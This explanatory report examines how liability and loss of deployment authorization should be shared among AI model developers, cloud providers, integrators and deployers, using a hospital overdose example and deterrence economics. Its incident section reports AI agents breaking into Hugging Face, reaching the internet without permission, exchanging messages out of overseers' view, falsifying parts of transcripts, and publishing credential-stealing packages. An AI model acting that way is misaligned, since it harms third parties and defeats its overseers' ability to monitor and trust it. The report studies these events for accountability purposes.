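# Who should lose authorization when a downstream AI deployment causes harm

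## What is an authorization to deploy AI, and who holds one?

An authorization to deploy AI is any permission that a firm needs in order to supply or run an AI model or a product that uses one. A government, a certifying body or the firm's software supplier may grant it. Most AI products depend on several firms, each with its own permissions. One firm trains the model, another rents out the computers it runs on, and others build the product and offer it to users. When the product harms someone, a regulator, a court or a supplier may have to decide which firm's permission to restrict, suspend or withdraw. The firm that offered the product to users may not have caused the harm, and sanctioning a firm further up the supply chain can shut down other products that never harmed anyone.

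### A hospital and its three suppliers

Suppose a hospital gives its staff an AI assistant that advises on medication. A software firm built the assistant using a general-purpose language model that another developer trained. The firm pays for access to the model and reaches it through the cloud company that hosts it. The assistant recommends a dose several times too high, a nurse follows the advice, and the patient nearly dies.

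Each of the four organizations has a role in the AI supply chain, called a layer. The company that trained the model and decided how to release it is the model developer. The cloud company is the platform provider, and a marketplace that sold access to the model would be one too. The software firm is the integrator. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the product with patients.

The developer, integrator and deployer of an AI product know different things about it. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, published by the software trade association BSA, describes what each one knows. A model developer knows how it designed and trained the model, but generally not what its customers do with it. An integrator knows what it changed. A deployer sees the actual use, hears the complaints and decides how much human checking to add, but typically can't see how the model was trained.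 So the developer in the hospital case may not know that a hospital relies on its model, and the hospital cannot tell whether the bad dose was caused by something in the training data. BSA concludes that legal duties should depend on the role. Software companies have an obvious interest in not answering for their customers' conduct, but the observation about who can see what is sound enough regardless of who makes it.

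A single company can fill several of these roles. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count seven kinds of actor between the chip factory and the end user. They place Google in four because it runs a cloud, supplies data through YouTube, trains models at Google DeepMind and offers the Gemini application to the public. They advise lawmakers to regulate the role rather than the corporation. If the cloud company in the hospital case had also trained the model, a regulator would have to determine which of the company's permissions the failure involved, because a hosting fault is a poor reason to stop it from training models.

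Laws and trade bodies divide the roles differently. BSA's categories are developers, integrators and deployers, with no separate one for the cloud company. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. (The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 3*, an online edition that marks the Act's 2026 amendments, has the same wording for both.) Under these definitions, BSA's integrator counts as a provider. The model developer is the provider of a model, the software firm is the provider of a system, and only the hospital is a deployer. The cloud company does not fit neatly, because the Act's distributor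 category covers firms that pass on finished systems and this company hosts only a model. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the state's AI statute, has only developers and deployers. It defines a deployer as any person who "deploys" a system for use in Texas, which could mean the hospital, the software firm or both.

A firm can also change roles without noticing. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, lists the ways an EU deployer can become a provider and take on heavier duties. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, significantly modifies one, or turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose such as medical diagnosis. Whether fine-tuning (training an existing model further on one's own data) has the same effect is contested. One recital of the EU AI Act can be read to make every firm that fine-tunes a model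 a provider, if only for the part it changed. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer prefer a narrower reading, in which the role changes only if the fine-tuning materially alters the risk, for instance by removing safety layers. They compare a Californian bill that set the threshold at $10 million spent on fine-tuning. A spending threshold is easy to apply, but it misses firms that make a model dangerous for less.

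### Who grants the permission

The hospital holds a state licence to operate, and its nurses and doctors hold licences to practise. It is less clear whether the assistant itself needs government approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, but according to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency's January 2026 guidance exempts some software for clinical decisions from being treated as a device if it meets four criteria. The CITI Program, which trains research staff, says one criterion is that the software supports a clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it. Alerts about harmful drug interactions typically qualify for the exemption. An assistant that only raises such alerts may therefore have no federal approval to lose, while one that tells the nurse what dose to give has a weaker claim to the exemption.

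In the EU, the software firm depends on the legal right to place a product on the market, which is looser than a licence. The provider of a high-risk system affixes the CE marking itself to indicate that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some permissions of this kind rest on a certificate from a "notified body", the Act's term for an officially recognized outside examiner, whose work includes testing, certification and inspection.

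Governments also grant permission as customers. After Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the US military use them without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, this effectively barred defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Nobody had alleged an injury like the patient's, and other customers could still buy from the company. But a firm that depends on government contracts could lose most of its business this way while keeping all its licences.

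The last kind of authorization is a contract between the firms. The software firm can use the model only as long as the cloud company and the developer let it. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a cloud company can revoke access in real time, much as a bank freezes an account, so the quickest sanction in the hospital case may come from a supplier rather than a public authority.

### What the permission covers

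Permissions differ in breadth as well as in origin, and the breadth decides who else suffers when the holder loses one.

| What it covers | In the hospital case | What stops if the holder loses it |
|---|---|---|
| A company | The hospital's operating licence | The hospital, including everything it does without AI |
| A model version | The developer's freedom to supply the version inside the assistant | Every product on that version, many with no link to medicine |
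| A product | The software firm's right to sell the assistant | New sales, and after a recall its use in every hospital that bought it |
| A single use | Permission to advise on doses | Dose advice; the assistant could still summarize notes |

Utah has the clearest working example of permission for a single use. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets the health company Doctronic use its AI to renew prescriptions. The permission lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The AI may renew only drugs on a fixed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed clinician originally prescribed them. The agreement doesn't cover anything else Doctronic offers on its website.

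Utah allows only licensed people to issue prescriptions, but under an agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce that restriction against the company as long as it keeps to the terms. The agreement is hardly a licence in form, and it disclaims any "endorsement or approval" of the technology. No cloud company or outside model developer is a party to it, so any action the state takes under the agreement applies only to Doctronic.

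Wider uses have needed separate pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah has added three, covering first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) lists Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI as the companies now involved and says two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

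### The ladder of sanctions

An authority that finds fault with the assistant can take several steps short of revoking its authorization. It can issue a warning, telling the firm what is wrong while leaving the product in use. It can impose a restriction, such as allowing the assistant to keep flagging drug interactions but requiring a pharmacist to approve any dose it recommends. A suspension removes an authorization temporarily, until a set date or until the holder meets set conditions. Those conditions often include recertification, a new examination that a model, product or firm must pass to keep or regain its authorization. A recall takes a product out of use. Revocation removes an authorization with no promise of return, and the holder must apply again to get it back.

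The steps do not always come in that order, partly because a recall applies to a product and a revocation applies to whoever holds the permission. A firm can recall one faulty version and keep its right to sell the next. EU law also separates recall from "withdrawal", which stops a system from reaching new customers. If the authorities only withdrew the assistant, the hospital that nearly killed a patient could keep using its copy, whereas a recall would disable that copy too.

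Texas's AI statute, in force since January 1, 2026, sets out sanctions in steps. The attorney general first sends the firm a written notice, and the firm has 60 days to cure the violation and document the cure. If it fails to, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction and a civil penalty. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it does not, and up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. A state agency may also suspend or revoke the firm's licence, put the firm on probation, or add a penalty of up to $100,000, but only if the firm has been found in violation and the attorney general recommends it.

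That last step applies only to people and firms that the agency has licensed. The hospital has a licence, but a model developer may well have none from any Texas agency, in which case it would face at most the penalty and the injunction. The statute probably would not cover the overdose anyway, because its main prohibitions on private firms require intent, such as an intent to discriminate or to encourage self-harm, and nobody intended the wrong dose. The hospital could still be in breach if it had failed to tell the patient that it was using AI, which Texas requires health care providers to disclose.

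Utah's arrangement is shorter and leaves more to discretion. If Doctronic fails in its obligations, the state may ask for fuller reports and a plan to put things right, and the agreement is void if the company cannot produce an adequate plan. Either side may also end the agreement at any time, for any reason. This discretion was first tested publicly in April 2026, when 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, which has only an advisory role, asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. They were concerned that the AI would authorize refills without proper clinical oversight. The regulators refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They wrote that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the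 second phase a physician checks each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third a physician checks only a random sample. Doctronic therefore started under a tight restriction and can earn a looser one. The regulators' reason for refusing was a good one in the first phase, but it would not justify a refusal in the third.

### Losing permission and paying money

Fines, such as the Texas penalties, go to the state rather than the patient, and the Texas statute gives no one a private right to sue. Damages go to the victim, usually through a court. Utah's licensing division has agreed not to act against Doctronic, but a patient harmed by the company's AI may still sue it. Utah's agreements with AI companies may combine restitution to users, civil fines and time to fix a fault, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

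The software firm could pay the fine, compensate the patient and keep running the assistant unchanged on the next ward, because neither payment requires it to stop. A suspension would protect the patients on that ward but would not help the one already hurt. The firm can often look up the maximum fine in advance, whereas losing its permission would end whatever business depended on it, which is the whole business for a company with one product.

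Damages are also much easier to divide than a suspension. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes how responsibility for an AI agent's harm can be divided among the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customized the agent and the user who gave it the task. A court can order each of the four to pay a share. A suspension is harder to divide because the assistant will either give dose advice or not, and suspending any one of several firms may be enough to stop it.

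### Powers that exist and powers that people have proposed

Most AI deployments need no general licence. The permissions in the hospital case come from contracts or from the rules for medicine, products and professions, but a shop can usually put a chatbot on its website without applying to any authority. At the federal level in the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. By its own terms, the section that creates the framework cannot be the basis for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. According to an analysis in Just Security, the president could not have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing or new act of Congress.

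In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that this turned the framework into de facto licensing, "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) uses the same label and notes that the government had still not published the framework in October. Anthropic lost the ability to supply particular models, and that ability is an authorization for the purposes of this report. China goes further. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes government vetting of models, describes how Beijing turned a registration process into a licensing regime, with a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

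Other powers have only been proposed. Some researchers want cloud companies to need government approval before they let a customer train a very large model, similar to the approval required for aircraft and nuclear plants; Curl and Rozenshtein list the idea as "speculative". In the hospital case, a health authority could act today against the hospital's licence, and the cloud company could close the software firm's account. In the United States, however, the model developer has no general licence for a regulator to revoke.

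## How can investigators tell which layer failed?

An authority investigating the overdose can revoke several permissions, including the hospital's licence and the software firm's right to sell the assistant. To choose sensibly between them, it needs to know how the wrong dose came about. The firm that caused the harm may not be the right one to sanction, but that is hard to decide without knowing which firm caused it.

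### Where the failure can start

Suppose the assistant told the nurse to give a whole day's medicine at once, four times the correct single dose. The mistake could have started in at least six places.

| Where it starts | How it could produce the overdose | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model confuses daily doses with single doses | Model developer: training data, test results |
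| Later fine-tuning | Extra training on old ward notes teaches it an outdated rule | Whoever did the fine-tuning, here the software firm |
| Platform settings or monitoring | The cloud company moves the product to a new model version without notice | Cloud company: version history, request logs |
| Product permissions and instructions | The software firm lets the assistant state doses without checking them against a limit | Software firm: instructions, code, record of changes |
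| Deployer's supervision | The hospital lets a nurse act on a dose that no pharmacist has seen | Hospital: procedures, staffing, training records |
| User | The nurse enters another patient's details | Hospital: patient record, saved conversation |

A failure can also come from how the parts combine, even when no single part is defective. The developer may have tested the model on questions that let it show its working, while the software firm told it to reply with one number, a reasonable instruction for a busy ward. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a risk may appear only once the finished system is in use. Testing each part beforehand does not rule it out, because statistical guarantees about separate components may not hold once a firm combines them (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, 2023).

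### Replay, swap and search

The investigator starts by rerunning the case with the same patient record, nurse's question, hidden instructions from the software firm, model version and settings. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run proves little. She might run the case 1,000 times and get the overdose in 30 of them, a rate of 3 percent. Even if she got none, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because zero failures in *n* runs is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to about 3/*n*. In a hospital group that asks for 1,000 doses a day, that rate would mean about three overdoses daily.

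Investigators can replay a failure only if someone saved what they need to reconstruct it. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, cites research that ranks a snapshot of the system at the moment of harm as the most important accountability mechanism. Makers of self-driving vehicles already save such snapshots. The log also has to show which services took part, since the output of one service can determine which service the product contacts next. Cobbe and colleagues warn that the full chain may become visible only after it has produced its result.

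Next, the investigator changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. She can swap the model, undo the fine-tuning, restore last month's instructions or turn on a dose limit. If the overdose rate falls from 3 percent to zero after a single change, whatever she changed contributed to the harm. The best replacement for a model is usually its previous version, because another company's model may respond differently to the same instructions for reasons unrelated to the fault.

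OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran such a swap in 2026 after its models broke into another company's systems during a test. According to its technical report, OpenAI measured how often models attacked out-of-scope systems during that test, first with the sparse instructions it uses in research and then with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. In preliminary experiments, the tendency could drop more than a hundredfold with the customer setup. OpenAI also gave records of the original runs to a second model that reviews risky actions, which would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results show that the configuration mattered, but they also favor the company's commercial products, so an outside investigator would want to repeat the work.

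Supervision is harder to test because a nurse who now knows the outcome can't make the original decision again under the same conditions. The investigator has to rely on records of how often staff rejected the assistant's doses, how much time they had, and what the hospital had told them to check.

Finally, she looks for the same fault in other products built on the same model. If a pharmacy's chatbot and a veterinary app also give a day's medicine as one dose, the model probably has a common defect, one that can appear in every product built on it. If only the hospital's assistant does so, she has more reason to suspect the software firm, but the model could still be at fault because the other products may catch the same error with a better dose check. She may also struggle to find those products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the documentation of who supplies whom as relatively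 underdeveloped.

### When both swaps remove the harm

Suppose the base model sometimes confuses daily and single doses, and the software firm had switched off the dose check because it slowed the assistant down. The investigator tests the system with both faults, with each fault alone, and with neither, running each version 1,000 times.

| | Dose check off | Dose check on |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 overdoses | 0 |
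| Replacement model | 0 | 0 |

The software firm can argue that a sound model would never have produced the dose, and the developer can argue that any competent medical product would have caught it. Both are right, because either fix alone would have prevented all of the harm. If the investigator assigned each firm the share that its own fix would have prevented, the shares would add up to 200 percent. More runs would not help, because the results are already as clear as they can be.

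The opposite pattern, in which either of two faults is enough to cause the harm, is easier to miss. If the model had learned a wrong dose and the software firm's drug table contained the same wrong dose, correcting only one would not prevent the overdose. An investigator who made only single changes would therefore clear both firms. She has to try changes in pairs as well. Six possible sources with two settings each already give 64 combinations, some of which involve people.

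So causal tests can establish that a firm contributed to the harm, but not that it should answer for it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing responsibility by each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. A swap can show only contribution. The investigator needs internal documents to learn whether the developer already knew about the dose confusion or had warned its customers to keep a check switched on.

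### What each firm can see

Four organizations hold those documents, and each sees only part of the chain, as BSA observed of the different roles. The cloud company can look up which model version answered and when, but may not know that the question concerned a patient. The developer may have complaints from other customers about the same fault, and the hospital would most want to see those.

Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". A firm may know little about companies only one or two steps away from it, and a customer that notices odd behaviour may be unable to tell where in the chain it began, why, or what to do about it. They also found that cloud AI services typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended, so providers may know little about the companies downstream of them.

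How much the developer can see depends on how it supplies the model. Brown explains that a developer keeps a lot of control over how its model is used if customers can only send queries, but knows much less about what happens to the model if it hands it over for them to retrain. Brown wants companies to report faults up the chain and pass notices of model changes down it. This requires a list of customers, which a developer cannot keep for an open-weight model because anyone can download and run it.

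Firms withhold risk information, most likely for commercial reasons, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Brown describes an Associated Press investigation of a company that sells gunshot detection to American police forces and treats its methods as a trade secret. The company withheld internal data even in criminal cases, so defence lawyers could not examine how the system had reached its results. The hospital's lawyers could be refused the same kind of data unless a court or regulator can compel disclosure.

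### Nine days to identify an operator

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The main intrusion ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had used an AI model to reconstruct the attack from this log within hours, but it still did not know whose agents had attacked it or whether they ran on a commercial or an open-weight model.

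At first, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that the agents were OpenAI's. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On July 19, a security alert drew OpenAI's attention to odd behaviour in an internal test, with no visible link to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) observes that this exchange is how OpenAI found out that it was the source. OpenAI (2026) said so publicly on July 21.

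Identification came nine days after the main intrusion began and four days after the public disclosure. The victim had a detailed record of what happened, and the operator had a record of who did it. They matched the two only when they compared credentials, which might have taken much longer if OpenAI had not asked.

OpenAI's own teams also failed to pass on evidence. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. After an alert on June 27, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages. Four companies with separate lawyers will probably share warnings less reliably than teams within one company.

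The safest log for an investigator is one that the system under investigation cannot write to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and some of the relevant activity was missing from their data. They estimated that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. There were so many transcripts that the investigators had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they considered often unreliable.

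The incident is an imperfect guide to the hospital case because OpenAI had trained the models and was running them itself, in a test with reduced safeguards, so no separate integrator or deployer could share the blame. Establishing whose agents these were took nine days, but establishing what had failed took until late August. OpenAI attributed the failure to a combination of training that had rewarded models for going out of bounds, test tasks that may have had no solution, flaws in shared software, and the missing safeguards. If four different firms had been responsible for these, each could have blamed the other three.

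### Who must report, and to whom

The EU AI Act has separate incident-reporting rules for AI systems and AI models. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that the duty begins once the provider has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, the provider must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most serious categories. The provider may file an incomplete report first. It must then investigate without altering the system in a way that could spoil later analysis of the causes.

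A deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system endangers health must tell the provider. The hospital would alert the software firm, which would report to the authority. As adopted, however, the Act limits Article 73 reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to the separate rules for devices. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the EU has also postponed some duties for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models.

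Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The medication assistant's developer would have to report only if its model were in that class. A cloud company that only hosts the model has no duty to report under either article, although it may hold the version history that explains the overdose.

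*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, finds several gaps in the reporting duty for models. Lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and never adapted it to models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading the Hugging Face break-in might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind the courts.

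LawAI also doubts that the duty covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI model that did most of the damage. The Act applied more clearly to the break-in because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on public sale that month. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

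Under California's law, three of the four categories of reportable incident cover only events that have already caused physical harm, and the state may not pass reports on to other developers exposed to the same failure. That removes the easiest way to search for a common defect. LawAI recommends letting the state send confidential alerts to those developers, compel records and testimony, and require firms to preserve evidence for five years.

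### Does the threat of revocation make firms hide evidence?

Suppose an authority revokes the software firm's permission whenever it learns of a serious overdose, regardless of who reports it. A firm that reports an overdose is certain to lose its business, while one that conceals it loses the business only if somebody finds out. Unless conscience or some other penalty deters it, the firm will conceal the overdose, and a harsher threat won't change that because the firm can lose its business only once. The authority therefore has to penalize reporting less than concealment. If it would discover 40 percent of concealed incidents, a firm that reports must lose less than 40 percent of what it would lose if caught concealing.

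Firms can also avoid creating evidence. LawAI points out that in California, a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. LawAI therefore wants developers to be required to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

There is little direct evidence that fear of revocation keeps AI companies quiet about incidents. OpenAI didn't report an incident in May, which is consistent with that fear, but LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be at least part of the reason. In July, OpenAI could hardly have stayed quiet, because Hugging Face had already gone to the public and the police. Still, what followed gave companies little reason to be open. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general demanded more details from OpenAI, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

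METR cannot revoke authorization, but its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information. An investigator whose access depends on a firm's goodwill has a reason to be gentle. A legal power to enter the firm's premises and copy its records would remove much of that reason.

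Protected reporting is meant to make honest reporting less risky. In the EU, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but the authority may still punish the conduct behind it. LawAI describes a stronger version from aviation, a safe harbour that shields the reporter from sanctions. It also describes a milder one, in which the AI Office would presume good faith from developers that report all their incidents and focus on monitoring them. No-blame investigation goes further by having causes investigated by people who do not decide on punishment, as in crash investigations.

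Either arrangement could protect a firm that ought to lose its permission. The usual answer is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. In the hospital case, the authority would promise not to revoke the software firm's permission because of what the firm itself reported. It could still switch off dose advice the same day to protect patients, and revoke the permission if the hospital's records showed recklessness or if the firm had lied. But the authority's promise would not bind the patient's lawyers. HSF Kramer expects future disputes to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why, so a firm with a bad record would still have a reason to withhold it.

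## Does the threat of revocation make firms safer than damages do?

Authorities threaten to revoke authorization mainly to make firms more careful, and courts award damages partly for the same reason. The threat of revocation can also lead firms to hide evidence. Which threat works better depends on how much the firm stands to lose under each, and a standard economic model of accidents provides a way to compare them.

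### A firm that pays for all the harm

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes a firm that chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More spending makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The total cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm, or *x + p(x)H*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident and *H* is the harm it does. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore minimizes the same total and chooses the level of care that is best for society. It stops spending when one more dollar would reduce the expected harm by one dollar.

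Suppose a small clinic uses the medication assistant, and an overdose would cause $10 million of harm. Having a pharmacist review the doses would cost $100,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of an overdose from 5 percent to 3 percent. That lowers the expected harm by $200,000 a year, so a clinic that has to pay for all the harm will hire the pharmacist.

Damages deter less when victims don't sue or can't trace the harm to its source. Shavell corrects for this by dividing the award by the probability that the firm has to pay. If only 40 percent of overdoses led to a payment, a court would need to award $25 million to give the clinic the same incentive as a $10 million award it was sure to pay.

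### A firm that loses its authorization

Now suppose the clinic pays no damages but may lose its authorization. Let *V* be the profit the clinic expects to earn with the authorization minus what it could earn by doing something else. Let *q* be the chance that it loses the authorization after harm, which depends on how likely the authority is to find out and then act. The clinic minimizes *x + p(x)qV*, so its incentive is the same as under full damages only if *qV = H*.

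The same $10 million harm gives very different results for a small deployer and a large model developer.

| | Small deployer | Large model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the authorization | $2 million | $5 billion |
| Chance of revocation that would match the harm | None; even certain revocation is too weak | 0.2 percent |
| What the firm saves by cutting the accident risk from 5 to 3 percent, if revocation is certain | $40,000 | $100 million |

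If the clinic is the small deployer, it will not hire the pharmacist, because doing so would cost $100,000 and save it $40,000. The developer, by contrast, would be willing to spend up to $100 million to prevent $200,000 of expected harm if revocation were certain. More likely, it would stop supplying clinics altogether, including those whose patients are safer with the assistant.

Imposing a small loss with near certainty makes more sense than revoking the developer's authorization after one such accident in 500. Random revocation could in theory give the developer the right incentive, but no authority could defend it, and the developer could hardly estimate the odds. The authority could instead withdraw a permission worth about $10 million, such as the right to supply the model for dosing. It could also suspend the developer briefly. If the whole authorization earns $500 million a year,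 a week's suspension costs almost $10 million, although it also interrupts service to every other customer.

For the small deployer, the authority has to add about $8 million to the $2 million authorization. A fine can add that much if the clinic belongs to a wealthy hospital group. If the clinic has few other assets, it can't pay the fine, so someone else, usually an insurer, has to guarantee payment.

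These sums change if the firm also pays damages. A clinic that pays the full $10 million in damages and then loses an authorization worth $2 million loses $12 million in total, which gives it a reason to buy safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent. The firm may also lose customers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a summary of empirical studies in which the reputational harm from a lawsuit deterred companies more than the money they stood to lose. An authority that ignores damages and lost customers will set its sanction too high.

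The formula also leaves out the protection that revocation provides. *Point-record driving licence and road safety* points out that taking away a driving licence both deters most drivers and keeps dangerous ones off the road. Similarly, a clinic that ignored every threat would still stop giving out doses once it lost its authorization. Revocation can therefore be worth using for protection even when it deters little.

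### Two firms that split the bill

When several firms split the damages for one product, each has less reason to take care. Suppose a developer and an integrator supply a product with an expected harm of $8 million. Each can spend $3 million to cut that harm by $4 million. Both should spend, because $6 million of care would remove $8 million of harm. But if they split damages equally, each saves only $2 million by spending $3 million, so neither spends.

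Economists call this moral hazard in teams, where moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the cost. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups whose members share what they produce together. He showed that if an outsider can see only the total output, no rule that divides exactly that total can give every member the right incentive. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains the proof. Since nobody can tell who held back, a shortfall has to cost every member enough to deter that member. With two members, each lost dollar of output has to cost each of them a dollar, but there is only one dollar to take away.

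The problem grows with the number of firms. In an example from *Tortfest* (Dillbary 2013), four bystanders could spend $60 to prevent an expected harm of $100, but each expects to pay only $25 in damages, so none of them acts. The hospital case also has four organizations.

Holmstrom's solution is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the total. If the developer and the integrator each had to bear the whole loss, each would save $4 million by spending $3 million. A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than a set standard requires, can achieve the same result. Suppose the standard is $3 million of care. If only one firm falls short, it pays for all the harm, and if both do, they split it. The table shows what the developer pays in care and expected damages, in millions of dollars.

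| Rule | Neither spends | Only the developer spends | Only the integrator spends | Both spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Each bears the whole loss | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Negligence | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Whatever the other firm does, the developer and the integrator each do better by not spending under the equal split and by spending under the other two rules.

Revocation can make each firm bear a full loss without any special accounting, because one firm's loss of its permission doesn't reduce what the other loses. For this to work, *qV* has to equal the whole harm for each firm. Together the two firms should then stand to lose twice the harm, which is the 200 percent total from the overdose tests, although that total is no use for dividing a bill between them.

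Charging every firm the full loss has drawbacks. The total payments exceed the victim's loss, so the surplus has to go to the state or to nobody. One fix was enough in those tests, and in such cases, Shavell notes, only the firm with the cheaper fix should act. Charging both firms the full loss doesn't determine which one will act, and each may wait for the other.

Cooter and Porat propose a milder version, in which each participant pays for all of the "excessive harm", the amount by which total harm exceeds the best achievable level. Nobody pays if everyone takes proper care, but if only the integrator takes too little, the developer pays too. The authority also has to know how much harm a careful industry would cause. It might be able to estimate that for common errors such as wrong doses, but could hardly do so for a catastrophe that has never happened.

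Under a negligence rule, a firm that took enough care owes no damages, and Shavell finds this rule superior to splitting strict liability between firms that decide separately. But the court has to work out how much care each firm should have taken and how much it did take. A firm may neglect any precaution that the court can't observe, because the standard doesn't cover it. Dividing damages by fault without a fixed standard is less reliable. Guttel and Leshem, in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, show that strictly liable firms with proportional shares take too little care when one firm's precautions can replace another's. When the precautions work only in combination, the firms compete to reduce their shares and spend too much on precautions.

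An authority can also make revocation depend on a standard, withdrawing authorization only from firms that failed to take specified precautions. Ramakrishnan describes how a negligence standard can let an AI company's lawyers tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin. The lawyers can't say this if the company faces the same ruin however careful it was.

Contracts can solve part of the problem before any authority gets involved. Shavell notes that firms acting together take the right amount of care because they count all their costs jointly. A developer and an integrator could agree on who will check doses and who will pay if the check fails. Such an agreement is hard to enforce when neither can see the other's work, and it may not include the cloud company or the hospital.

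### Firms that cannot pay

Damages deter a firm only up to the amount it can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. A firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for may take too little care, and it may also enter a business it ought to stay out of. Shavell illustrates this with an electric utility that has assets of $100 million and builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

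Large AI developers can have the same problem, because the worst harm they might cause exceeds what they own. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show the cost of each programme plus the expected loss.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer under strict liability |
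|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $400 million | $205 million |

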